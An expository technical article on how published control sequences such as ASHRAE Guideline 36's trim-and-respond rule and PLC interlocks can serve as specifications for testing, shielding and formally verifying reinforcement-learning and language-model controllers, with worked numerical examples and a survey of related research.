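# Standardized control sequences as reference specifications for checking learned controllers

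## Control sequences, learned controllers and the idea of checking one against the other

Automatic controllers run the fans and valves of large buildings, factory machinery and the control surfaces of airliners. For most of this equipment, engineers have written down how the controller should behave: which reading triggers which action, how fast a command may change, and which two devices must never run at once. Researchers and companies now also run such equipment with learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. One example is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A newer variant is the language-model controller, a large language model that reads sensor values as text and returns commands for the equipment.

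A learned controller comes with no written statement of what it should do. Its designers can state the aim of the training, such as low energy use and comfortable rooms, and print the network's weights, but an inspector cannot tell from either how the controller will respond on a cold Monday morning with a failed sensor. Yet a written statement often exists already for the same fan or valve, because somebody had to program a conventional controller for it. Engineers could use that statement as the specification. They could test or prove that the learned controller agrees with it, or use the old rules to keep the new controller within limits while it runs. How well this works depends on what the old documents contain, which varies considerably between industries.

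### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

A sequence of operation is a written description of how a piece of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) equipment in a building should respond to each operating condition. In *Fast Lanes and On-Ramps*, Cheng, Eubanks and colleagues describe how designers have usually written a few vague paragraphs per machine, and installers have filled the gaps by adapting the program from their last job. ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, first published Guideline 36 in 2018 to replace these with a common, detailed set of sequences. The guideline consists of English prose and tables, and the current edition is 306 pages long (ASHRAE, 2024). A technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019), written with contractors' programs rather than neural networks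 in mind, gives the guideline's purpose as providing "a reference set" of sequences for air-side equipment.

A standing ASHRAE committee writes and revises Guideline 36, and ASHRAE (2026) approved an addendum to the 2024 edition in February 2026. In a notice printed with an early addendum, ASHRAE (2019) described a guideline as covering areas with a variety of approaches, "none of which must be precisely correct". The American National Standards Institute, which requires a formal consensus process, has approved later addenda, but compliance is voluntary until a legislature makes it compulsory. California's 2025 building energy code requires Guideline 36 logic for a handful of energy measures, according to Cheng and colleagues.

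Factories, waterworks and power stations rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read inputs, run a program and write outputs in a repeating scan cycle. The plant's own engineers or a contractor write the program, commonly in one of the languages of the international standard IEC 61131-3, which specifies how to write PLC programs but not what they should do. Much of the engineering knowledge is in interlocks, conditions that block a command regardless of the rest of the program. For example, an interlock may prevent a pump from starting while its suction valve is closed, or prevent two valves from being open at the same time if together they would join a pressurised line to an open tank. Most interlocks come from the hazard analysis for one plant, so no equivalent of Guideline 36 collects them across industries. Owners enforce them through acceptance tests,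 and functional-safety standards such as IEC 61511 also apply to interlocks that protect people.

The counterpart in aviation is the control law, the rule a flight control computer uses to turn pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. The manufacturer's engineers write the laws for each aircraft type. Many include explicit limits, for instance on angle of attack or bank angle, that hold even when the pilot moves the stick all the way. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify the aircraft, including its control laws, before an airline can fly passengers in it, and must approve any later change to the laws. Control laws are the most binding of the three bodies of rules and the hardest for an outsider to read, because manufacturers keep the details confidential. HVAC sequences have the weakest legal backing, but anyone can buy,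 simulate and debate them.

### Trim and respond, worked through

One Guideline 36 rule for variable-air-volume systems is short enough to follow completely, and it shows how exact the published text is. These systems are the usual arrangement in large offices and schools. A central air handler heats or cools air, and a fan pushes it through ducts to many zones. Each zone has a box at its entrance with a damper, a flap that opens to admit more air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a real air handler at the British Columbia Institute of Technology as its reference plant. It feeds seven such boxes, which serve six classrooms and an office area.

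A feedback loop adjusts the fan's speed to hold the air pressure in the duct at a setpoint, rather than responding directly to room temperatures, as OpenModelica's *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints.SupplyFan* (2025) documents. A setpoint that is too high wastes fan power, because the dampers sit nearly closed and the fan has to push air against them. If it is too low, some rooms lack air even with the dampers fully open. Cheng and colleagues cite field measurements in which adjusting the setpoint cut fan energy by up to 35 percent compared with leaving it fixed.

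Guideline 36 adjusts it by trim and respond, a rule that lowers a shared setpoint step by step and raises it when enough zones ask for more. "Asking" has a concrete meaning. In ASHRAE's worked example a zone's controller sends a request once its damper is more than 95 percent open and withdraws it when the damper falls below 85 percent. The rule has nine parameters, for which ASHRAE (2024) gives these defaults in the case of duct pressure:

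| Parameter | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| SP0 | Setpoint while the fan is off and at the start | 120 Pa |
| SPmin | Lowest permitted setpoint | 25 Pa |
| SPmax | Highest permitted setpoint | Design maximum of the duct |
| Td | Wait between fan start and the first adjustments | 10 minutes |
| T | Time step | 2 minutes |
| I | Number of requests to ignore | 10% of zones, rounded |
| SPtrim | Change when requests are few | −12 Pa |
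| SPres | Change per request above I | +15 Pa |
| SPres-max | Largest response in one step | +32 Pa |

Write $s_k$ for the setpoint after step $k$ and $R_k$ for the number of requests at that step. For duct pressure, where the response is positive, the change is

$$\Delta_k = \begin{cases} SP_{trim} & \text{if } R_k \le I \\ \min\big(SP_{res}\,(R_k - I),\; SP_{res\text{-}max}\big) & \text{if } R_k > I \end{cases}$$

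and the new setpoint is

$$s_k = \min\big(SP_{max},\; \max(SP_{min},\; s_{k-1} + \Delta_k)\big).$$

The same rule also resets temperatures. For the supply-air temperature of a cooling system, the signs are reversed. The trim is +0.1°C and the response is −0.2°C per request, so the cap applies to the magnitude of the response, not its signed value.

This example uses a building with 20 zones, so I is 2, and a duct whose design maximum is well above 200 Pa. The fan starts at 11:50 and the rule becomes active at 12:00. The request counts below come from an illustration in ASHRAE (2021), which uses slightly different parameters (a trim of 10 Pa and a cap of 37 Pa) and ends at 187 Pa. An older form of the rule explains the last column.

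| Time | Requests | Change | Setpoint | Setpoint under the older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | – | – | 120 Pa | 120 Pa |
| 12:02 | 1 | −12 | 108 Pa | 108 Pa |
| 12:04 | 2 | −12 | 96 Pa | 96 Pa |
| 12:06 | 3 | +15 | 111 Pa | 99 Pa |
| 12:08 | 4 | +30 | 141 Pa | 117 Pa |
| 12:10 | 6 | +32 (60, capped) | 173 Pa | 137 Pa |
| 12:12 | 3 | +15 | 188 Pa | 140 Pa |
| 12:14 | 0 | −12 | 176 Pa | 128 Pa |

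If no zone had sent a request, the setpoint would have reached its minimum of 25 Pa at the eighth step. In practice the setpoint keeps cycling slowly, which ASHRAE considers a sign of a healthy loop.

In the 2018 edition, the trim applied at every step, including steps with a response. With today's default values, one request above the limit would therefore have moved the setpoint by −12 + 15 = +3 Pa. If the trim and response were equal in size, they cancelled out and the setpoint did not move. In August 2019, ASHRAE changed the logic to trim *or* respond but kept the name "trim and respond".

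The older form still appears in code. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the sequences in the Control Description Language (CDL), which ASHRAE Standard 231 defines so that engineers can simulate, translate and compare sequences by machine. The default duct-pressure values in the laboratory's *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV* match the guideline's, with a placeholder of 1000 Pa for the design maximum and a fixed 2 for the ignored requests. But in the trim-and-respond block, part of the laboratory's *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36.Generic*, the connections add the trim amount to the response, and in the block's description the setpoint is trimmed at every time step. The English text and the CDL version therefore produce different setpoints from the same inputs, 48 Pa apart after seven steps. The gap would probably be smaller in a real building, because higher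 pressure lets dampers close, which removes requests. Still, anyone checking a learned controller against "the Guideline 36 setpoint" has to specify whether that setpoint comes from the English text or the CDL version.

The number of ignored requests raises a similar problem. Until February 2024 its default for most resets was 2, regardless of system size, and ASHRAE noted that projects seldom changed it. The new default for a building with 60 zones is 6, so five simultaneous requests, which would have raised the pressure under the old default, now lower it. ASHRAE also requires engineers to tune the trim, response and time step for stable control, so the rule in force in a particular building is the formula plus that building's own values.

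### What a learned controller does instead

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the controller receives the current readings, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad \text{for example with } r_t = -E_t - \lambda D_t,$$

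where $E_t$ is the energy used in step $t$, $D_t$ measures how far rooms have strayed from the comfort range, $\lambda$ sets the price of discomfort against energy, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps a little less weight. The reward is a written statement of a kind. It scores results, though, and contains nothing like "lower the setpoint by 12 Pa if at most two zones ask for more". A condition that turns up once a year hardly moves the average, so a controller can earn an excellent score and still do something in that condition that no engineer would accept.

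Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish several ways to connect a learned controller to a plant. It can tune the gains of an existing feedback loop, replace that loop, work together with a predictive model, or choose setpoints and schedules for the ordinary loops to follow. The choice affects how an engineer can compare the controller with a control sequence. If the controller outputs a duct-pressure setpoint, the engineer can compare it directly with the setpoint from trim and respond. If it drives the fan speed directly, there is no setpoint to compare, so the engineer has to compare fan speeds or measured pressures, which also depend on the duct, the fan and the tuning of the conventional loop.

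With a language-model controller, ordinary software collects the readings, turns them into text (zone temperatures, damper positions, the current setpoint, perhaps the last hour's history) and adds instructions that state the goal and the reply format. The model replies in text, and a small conventional program called a parser extracts the command. Other code then clips the value to fixed limits before writing it to the equipment. The cycle repeats some minutes later.

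Clipping guarantees only that the value is permitted. Suppose the model outputs "0.5" in inches of water, the American unit, in which 0.5 corresponds to 120 Pa. A parser that expects pascals interprets this as 0.5 Pa, the clipping raises it to 25 Pa, and the fan slows to its lowest pressure when the model's output was meant to set the normal one. The designers also have to decide what happens when the parser finds no number, and whether the same readings must always produce the same command. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, cite a study in which a multi-agent workflow gave varying recommendations from run to run. They reviewed 66 papers published up to March 2026, including one on a system that issued setpoints in a real office, and judged none ready for immediate adoption. Stronger models have probably replaced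 most of those tested, but the parser and the limits around the model need the same care with a better model.

### Recipe, reference implementation or source of properties

A programmer can use a published sequence as instructions for building a controller. ASHRAE wrote Guideline 36 for this purpose, and the current edition (ASHRAE, 2024) includes functional tests to confirm that an installer has implemented the sequences. A neural network trained on rewards cannot meaningfully pass such tests, because it has no trim amount and does not count requests. A language-model controller is different because its designers can paste the sequence into its instructions and ask it to follow the steps.

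Alternatively, engineers can turn the sequence into a reference implementation, a trusted program whose outputs they treat as correct. They feed the same readings to the program and the learned controller and check for conformance, meaning that the two agree within a stated tolerance. With this method, engineers don't have to define good control any further. But it carries over every arbitrary detail of the reference, such as the 48 Pa difference between two versions of one rule. People also usually train a controller in the hope that it will do better than the existing sequence, which requires some disagreement with it.

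Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Example Application* simulates two ASHRAE sequences, one published in 2006 and the other from a 2016 draft of Guideline 36, on the same model of one office floor in Chicago. Both kept the rooms within their temperature limits apart from small violations. The 2006 sequence used 28.97 kWh of electricity per square metre a year, and the draft used 18.94. If the 2006 sequence had been the reference implementation, with a tight tolerance, the Guideline 36 draft would have failed the test.

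The remaining option is to use the sequence as a source of properties. A property is a statement that must hold of every permitted behaviour, such as "two valves are never open together". From trim and respond one can extract several:

- The setpoint always lies between 25 Pa and the design maximum of the duct.
- It never rises by more than 32 Pa or falls by more than 12 Pa in one two-minute step.
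- It does not fall while more than I zones are asking for pressure, nor rise while I or fewer are.

The current rule and its older form both satisfy all of these properties, so the check does not depend on which version is used. But a controller that always keeps the setpoint at 120 Pa also satisfies them, even though its rooms get too little air. Excluding it requires another property, such as that the setpoint must rise within ten minutes if requests stay above the limit and the setpoint is not already at its maximum.

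Guideline 36 does not include a list of such properties, so somebody has to decide which details of the sequence express a real need. The floor and ceiling are plausible candidates. The 12 Pa limit on each fall is a tuning value that ASHRAE expects engineers to change, so a learned controller that drops the pressure by 20 Pa in an empty building may be doing nothing wrong. A sequence can also break a property that its writers intended. ASHRAE (2024) had to correct request logic that could generate requests even when the associated control loop or valve was not above 95 percent. A reference implementation copied from the old steps would have had the same fault, whereas checking the property "no request below 95 percent" would have exposed it. Properties therefore look like the more promising use of a sequence for checking learned controllers, although choosing them requires human judgement.

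### Checking before use and bounding in operation

Engineers can check the controller against a reference or a set of properties before it operates any equipment. They can run it on recorded or simulated days and compare outputs, or they can attempt a proof. Model checking, for example, automatically searches all behaviours of a model and either proves a property or returns a counterexample. A proof covers conditions that the test days did not include, but it holds only for the model of the building or machine, so it does not cover a jammed damper that the modeller left out.

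The other approach leaves the learned controller unproven and limits what it can do while it runs. The clipping step in the language-model loop is the simplest case. A fuller version is run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks an untrusted controller and, when necessary, corrects it with or switches to a trusted backup controller. The published sequence's properties can determine when the monitor steps in, and its recipe, programmed in the ordinary way, can serve as the backup. The monitor deals only with conditions that occur on the real equipment, so this approach doesn't require a complete model in advance. It does require working sensors and enough time to act. A two-minute step in a duct leaves plenty of time, but an aircraft near a stall may leave the monitor a second or less.

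The handover also needs a rule, because trim and respond computes each setpoint from its own previous one. If a learned controller has brought the duct pressure to 260 Pa when the monitor intervenes, the backup can start from there and trim down by 12 Pa a step, taking about 24 minutes to return to 120 Pa. It can instead restart at 120 Pa immediately, but that breaks the limit on how fast the setpoint may fall.

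## Theory: what it can mean for a learned controller to satisfy a published sequence

A learned controller can satisfy a published sequence in at least four senses. Its outputs can match the sequence's, it can obey properties taken from the sequence, it can stay within a band around the sequence's output, or it can perform the task at least as well as the sequence does. The same behaviour may satisfy the sequence in one sense but not in another.

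Suppose an office empties for lunch. At 12:00 the duct-pressure setpoint is 180 Pa, and from then on no zone requests more pressure. Trim and respond, the Guideline 36 rule, lowers the setpoint by 12 Pa every two minutes. A learned controller lowers it by 72 Pa at once and holds it there.

| Time | Trim and respond | Learned controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 180 Pa | 180 Pa | 0 |
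| 12:02 | 168 Pa | 108 Pa | 60 Pa |
| 12:04 | 156 Pa | 108 Pa | 48 Pa |
| 12:06 | 144 Pa | 108 Pa | 36 Pa |
| 12:08 | 132 Pa | 108 Pa | 24 Pa |
| 12:10 | 120 Pa | 108 Pa | 12 Pa |
| 12:12 | 108 Pa | 108 Pa | 0 |

From 12:02 to 12:10, the learned controller's setpoint averages 25 percent below the published sequence's. This saves fan energy, which may be why the owner bought the controller. The drop could also be a fault, because if pressure falls that fast, dampers throughout the building may open together, overshoot and start to oscillate. An inspector can't tell from the setpoints alone whether the drop is a useful saving or a fault.

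### Agreement in value and time

Exact equality at every instant is too much to ask even of two conventional controllers, because clocks drift and processors round differently. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore define closeness with one tolerance for time, τ, and another for value, ε. They had in mind engineers who first build a simple model, of an engine controller for example, and later a production version that should still behave like it. Let $y$ be the sequence's setpoint and $y'$ the learned controller's. The two conform if for every sample time $t$ in the test there is a sample time $t'$ with

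$$|t - t'| < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |y(t) - y'(t')| < \varepsilon,$$

and if the same holds with $y$ and $y'$ exchanged. The full definition also counts mode switches, such as a fan turning on, and compares only samples with equal counts. This makes it suitable for hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with sudden switches.

With τ at two minutes or less, only simultaneous samples are compared, and the 72 Pa drop conforms only if ε exceeds 60 Pa. Raising τ to three minutes lowers the threshold to 48 Pa, and raising it to five minutes lowers it to 36 Pa. Larger values of τ don't lower it further, because trim and respond passes through 144 Pa on its way down, and the learned controller never sets a value between 180 and 108 Pa, so its closest setting is 36 Pa away.

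Agreement is valuable because it lets an engineer reuse what is already known about the sequence. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, make conformance the condition for transferring verification results from a model to the real system. However, a transferred bound can be looser than the original by up to ε. If the sequence never goes below 25 Pa and the learned controller conforms to it within an ε of 37 Pa, the engineer can conclude only that the controller never goes below −12 Pa, which doesn't rule anything out.

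To look for violations, Abbas and colleagues run both systems on the same inputs while an optimiser varies those inputs and the starting conditions. The optimiser minimises a number that measures how far the pair is from breaking the tolerance, and a negative value indicates a counterexample. The method needs only the outputs, so it works on neural networks and other black boxes. If the search finds nothing, the evidence for conformance is only probabilistic. It is also hard to give both controllers the same inputs in a building, because zones send requests in response to the pressure they get. An engineer can feed recorded requests to both controllers, which leaves out the learned controller's effect on the requests, or give each controller its own simulated building, which lets their inputs diverge.

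Abbas and colleagues concede that their definition is stricter than a particular application may need. In one of their looser examples, a microchip may differ from its reference model after waking up, provided the two agree again within a fixed time. The duct example passes this rule if that time is set to ten minutes, but the rule doesn't limit how far a system and its reference may diverge in the meantime. Other definitions exist, and the choice among them matters. Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha compared two in *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* and found that they coincide only under certain assumptions. The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives guidance on choosing one.

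### Properties and shields

Engineers usually write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, and $F\,p$ means that it holds eventually. A property φ permits some histories of inputs and outputs and excludes the rest. A controller $C$ satisfies φ if φ permits every history that $C$ can produce:

$$\mathcal{L}(C) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(\varphi).$$

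In this notation, with $s$ for the setpoint, $R$ for the number of requests and $I$ for the number to ignore, the properties of trim and respond include

$$\begin{aligned}
&G\,(25 \le s \le SP_{max}),\\
&G\,(R > I \rightarrow s \text{ does not fall}),\\
&G\,(s \text{ falls by at most 12 Pa per step}).
\end{aligned}$$

The drop to 108 Pa stays within the pressure limits and follows the rule about requests, but it exceeds the limit on the size of each decrease. An engineer who had left that limit off the list would accept the controller. Even a proof that the controller obeys the whole list doesn't cover behaviour that the list leaves out.

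Such a proof may be infeasible for a large neural network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead enforce the property with a shield, a program computed automatically from the property that runs between the controller and the equipment. The shield either gives the controller a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. In the duct, a shield built from the three properties above would replace a setpoint of 108 Pa with one of at least 168 Pa.

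Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the computation with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They combine these requirements with the rough model of the flows into a game of 602 states. In each round the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve position. An algorithm then finds the states from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to such states. It stops the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres because, once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres.

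Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded controller never violates the property and that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation. Both proofs assume that the real tank stays within the model, so the guarantee no longer holds if a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second. Their method also covers only safety properties, those whose violations always show up after a finite time. It can handle "the setpoint rises within ten minutes" but not "the setpoint eventually rises", because a controller that has not yet raised the setpoint still might.

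### A band around the sequence's output

An engineer can also run the sequence alongside the learned controller and limit the distance between their outputs:

$$|u_L(t) - u_S(t)| \le \beta.$$

The usual way to build this is to let the network output only a correction $c$, which conventional code limits before adding it to the sequence's command:

$$u(t) = u_S(t) + \min\big(\beta, \max(-\beta,\, c(t))\big).$$

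Roboticists call this arrangement residual reinforcement learning. The bound holds by construction for any network, trained or not, so nobody has to analyse the weights.

The freedom the bound leaves depends on what $u_S$ refers to. With a band of 20 Pa, if the sequence keeps its own history, as in the table, the learned controller can go to 148 Pa at 12:02 and then to 136, 124 and 112 Pa. It reaches 108 Pa at 12:10, one step ahead of trim and respond. If the sequence instead starts each step from the setpoint actually in force, the controller can lower the setpoint by 32 Pa a step and reach 108 Pa at 12:06. The band then acts as a rate limit, and over an hour the controller can drift as far from the original sequence as the pressure limits allow. The immediate drop needs a band of 60 Pa in either case.

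Limiting how far a learned controller's commands can differ from the sequence's does not limit how far the results can differ. Trim and respond would partly offset a constant correction of −20 Pa, because zones short of air would send requests and the sequence would raise its own setpoint. A correction that jumps between −20 and +20 Pa every two minutes stays within the same limit but could keep the dampers moving all day.

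### No worse than the sequence

If an owner cares about energy and comfort rather than setpoints, the natural comparison is between results. Write $\rho(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a controller $\pi$, and $\pi_b$ for the baseline, here the published sequence. Safe policy improvement is a family of methods for finding a new controller from recorded data such that

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

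where ζ is a tolerated shortfall and δ a tolerated risk of error.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. The test computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from days on which another controller was in charge. For this it multiplies each day's result by the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

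which is large if the candidate would probably have taken the recorded actions and small if it would not. If the bound falls short of the level that the user has chosen, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

The 72 Pa drop does badly here for a reason unrelated to its merits. Trim and respond lowered the setpoint by 12 Pa on every recorded lunch hour. The learned controller would never have chosen a 12 Pa drop, so the numerator is zero and the day adds nothing to the estimate. Thomas and colleagues note that their estimate is too low when two controllers take different actions, so the likely result is "no solution found". To evaluate the larger drop, someone would have to vary the sequence on purpose, for example by making larger drops on some days in an empty building.

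Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, build this caution into training. The new controller must copy the baseline's probability of taking an action in any state where the data contain fewer than a chosen number of examples of that action. The log contains no 72 Pa drops and the baseline's probability of making one is zero, so the trained controller never makes one either. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, relax the rule by letting the controller depart from the baseline by an amount that shrinks gradually as uncertainty grows, but an action with no data still has the most uncertainty.

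Laroche and colleagues prove that their controller meets the inequality, but the proof has limited practical value. They give a formula for the number of examples needed to guarantee a given ζ. Consider a toy problem with 50 states, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, so that the largest possible total is 20. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 56 million examples of every action in every state. At one step every two minutes, collecting them would take over 200 years for each combination. With 100 examples, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is larger than any shortfall that could occur. The practical support for the method comes from experiments. Over 100,000 repetitions in small simulated worlds, it did better than its competitors both on average and in the worst one percent of runs.

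The guarantee also weakens with repetition. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a new driving policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's performance. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next round. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017), Thomas corrected the bound on the chance of ever accepting a bad policy in $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5 percent and monthly retraining, the bound reaches 100 percent after 20 months.

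All these methods assume that the future resembles the data, which is doubtful for a building whose tenants change. They also compare averages, so a controller can look better for using less energy over the year even if it lets a heating coil freeze in January. Setting separate limits for energy, comfort and equipment damage helps, as long as the damage is common enough to appear in the log.

### Strict or useful

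An engineer who wants to allow the 72 Pa drop can loosen any of the four relations until it passes.

| Relation | What the drop requires | What the relation then still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | τ above 4 minutes and ε above 36 Pa | A floor below 0 Pa, so in effect none |
| Properties | No limit on each fall | Pressure limits, and no fall while many zones ask for air |
| Band | β of at least 60 Pa | If the sequence sets 100 Pa, anything from 40 to 160 Pa |
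| No worse | Data from days with such drops | Average results only |

The central dilemma in using a sequence as a specification is how strictly the learned controller must agree with it. Strict agreement would give the controller the sequence's known strengths, but it would also rule out the improvement for which the owner adopted learning. A requirement loose enough to permit that improvement guarantees little.

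Properties do best in the table because an engineer can loosen one and keep the others, but this requires knowing which one to loosen. A published sequence mixes safety limits, comfort aims, energy heuristics and arbitrary defaults without labelling them. The ceiling on duct pressure might protect the ductwork, or the designer might only have seen no use for more pressure. The limit of 12 Pa per step might keep the dampers from oscillating, or it might be a default that nobody has revisited. Even the water-tank formula joins the rule against overflowing and the rule about valve wear with a plain "and", so the shield enforces both equally strictly. The wear rule is also why the cutoff is at 93 litres; if the valve could close after one second, a cutoff of about 97 would be enough.

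Comparing editions of a sequence helps the engineer a little in deciding which details to leave open. A detail that a committee has reversed, such as Guideline 36's default response to a few requests in a large building, is unlikely to be a safety limit, so the engineer can leave it open. But a number that has stayed the same through every revision isn't necessarily a safety limit, because the committee may never have reconsidered it.

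Property extraction therefore resolves the dilemma only in part, for limits with a known physical reason. The requirement behind the fall limit is probably that the dampers do not oscillate. This requirement concerns the building rather than the setpoint, so checking it takes a model of the building. The energy heuristics are better judged by comparing results, since the learned controller is meant to outperform them. An engineer who sorts a sequence this way will use several of the relations together, enforcing the hard limits with a shield and judging the rest on performance.

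### What a second program can reveal

Software testers face a related difficulty called the oracle problem. A test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, but for most inputs nobody knows the correct output in advance. A common remedy is to write a second implementation and compare its outputs with those of the first.

If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the text behind them is ambiguous, but the comparison doesn't show which. The English and CDL versions of trim and respond disagree in this way. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because two programmers who work from the same faulty paragraph will probably reproduce the fault. Abbas and colleagues still defend comparison with a reference. Parts of a specification often exist only in plain language, and much of a complex system's behaviour isn't specified at all, so checking the listed properties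 misses things that a side-by-side run would show. They add that confidence in the implementation then comes from confidence in the model. In their engine example, engineers had derived the model from the implementation, so agreement shows that the simplification was faithful but is little evidence of whether the engine control is any good.

Disagreement between a learned controller and the sequence is much less informative than disagreement between two conventional programs. A network trained on rewards is supposed to differ from the sequence. A year has 262,800 two-minute steps, so if the two differ noticeably in one step out of twenty, there are about 13,000 differences to explain. A network trained to imitate the sequence will also reproduce its mistakes, which makes its agreement with the sequence less informative.

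### The specification as the hard part

Researchers who want mathematical guarantees for much more powerful AI systems have run into the same difficulty. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose that such a system should come with a world model that predicts the effects of its outputs, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas people usually care about outcomes. For example, a limit on the setpoint's fall can be checked without a world model, but a requirement that the dampers do not oscillate needs one.

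Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are difficult and models are imperfect, and show how to account for some of the imperfection. If a model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a building model that is wrong once in a thousand steps, this lower bound is 49 percent over a day of 720 steps. The bound is therefore high only when the model is very good or the horizon is short.

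Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are not coming soon. He uses the Perseverance Mars lander to show what verification can achieve. Its engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission to software. He expects AI to help with proving, but thinks the hardest parts are modelling and specification, which come first. He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. That question applies to buildings, where technicians tune parameters on site and a vendor may retrain the network.

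Much of Dickson's case rests on viruses, human bodies and misinformation, which are far harder to model than a duct. In her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann narrows the claim to control problems in well-understood domains, such as electrical grids, and considers the approach unsuited to chatbots. (By that distinction, the approach suits a language-model controller if its only output is a number that other code checks.) She answers that engineers can list the conditions the system must not enter, without defining safety in general, and treat performance separately. They can even verify only that a trusted backup controller could still recover the system. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the specification may contain probabilities, so the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero.

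A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, but praised her plans for monitoring systems as they run. A more useful distinction comes from the discussion under Dickson's post, where one participant thought it feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors at once in opposite directions, but saw no way even to state that a program will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's server. Interlocks and pressure limits resemble the motor example, while "the occupants will be comfortable and nothing will break" is closer to the server example. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. This argument bears more on general-purpose systems than on a three-line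 property of a setpoint.

Later events have confirmed Dickson's expectation about proving. The AI company Anthropic has published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had expected to take years (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). The hard part for people is rewriting a proof with every step spelled out so that a program such as Lean can check it.

Mathematicians had long agreed on the theorem's one-line statement and what it means. For a learned controller, the statement to be proved is itself in dispute, and easier proofs help settle it only indirectly. An engineer can now write down a candidate property, have software try to prove that the published sequence obeys it, and study the counterexample if the attempt fails. But for the limit of 12 Pa per step, the software would return a valid proof and the engineer still would not know whether the building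 needs the limit.

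## Formal proof: PLC logic and the programs language models write for it

Interlocks are good candidates for formal proof because they are short and mostly Boolean, someone can usually give the physical reason for each one, and researchers have model-checked PLC programs for more than twenty years. Language models now write PLC programs as well as HVAC sequences in CDL. In some systems, the same model also writes the properties its program must satisfy.

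### From the scan cycle to a proof

A PLC's scan typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on a PLC verification tool. During each scan, the program runs once from top to bottom and the inputs keep their values, so a checker can treat the controller as a loop. On each pass, the checker gives every input an arbitrary value, runs the program once, tests the property, and carries the stored variables over to the next pass. Because the inputs are arbitrary, a proof covers every sequence of button presses and sensor readings, including ones that could never occur in the plant.

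Take a motor that can turn both ways. Output $F$ closes one contactor, a heavy relay, to run it forward, and output $R$ closes another to run it in reverse. Closing both short-circuits the supply. The operator's panel sends the requests $f$ and $r$. Suppose an engineer wants to block forward running while reverse is on, and writes these two lines in this order:

$$F := f \wedge \neg R, \qquad R := r.$$

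The property is $G\,\neg(F \wedge R)$. Starting with both outputs off, a checker returns this counterexample:

| Scan | f | r | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In scan 1 the first line reads $R$ before the second line has switched it on. The overlap disappears one scan later, after perhaps 10 milliseconds, so a tester who presses both buttons and looks a second later sees only $R$ on. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests miss such brief errors, using 157 cases in which a language model's PLC program deviated from a correct reference program. Comparing outputs only at every fifth scan missed 34 of them, and comparing only the final scan missed 98.

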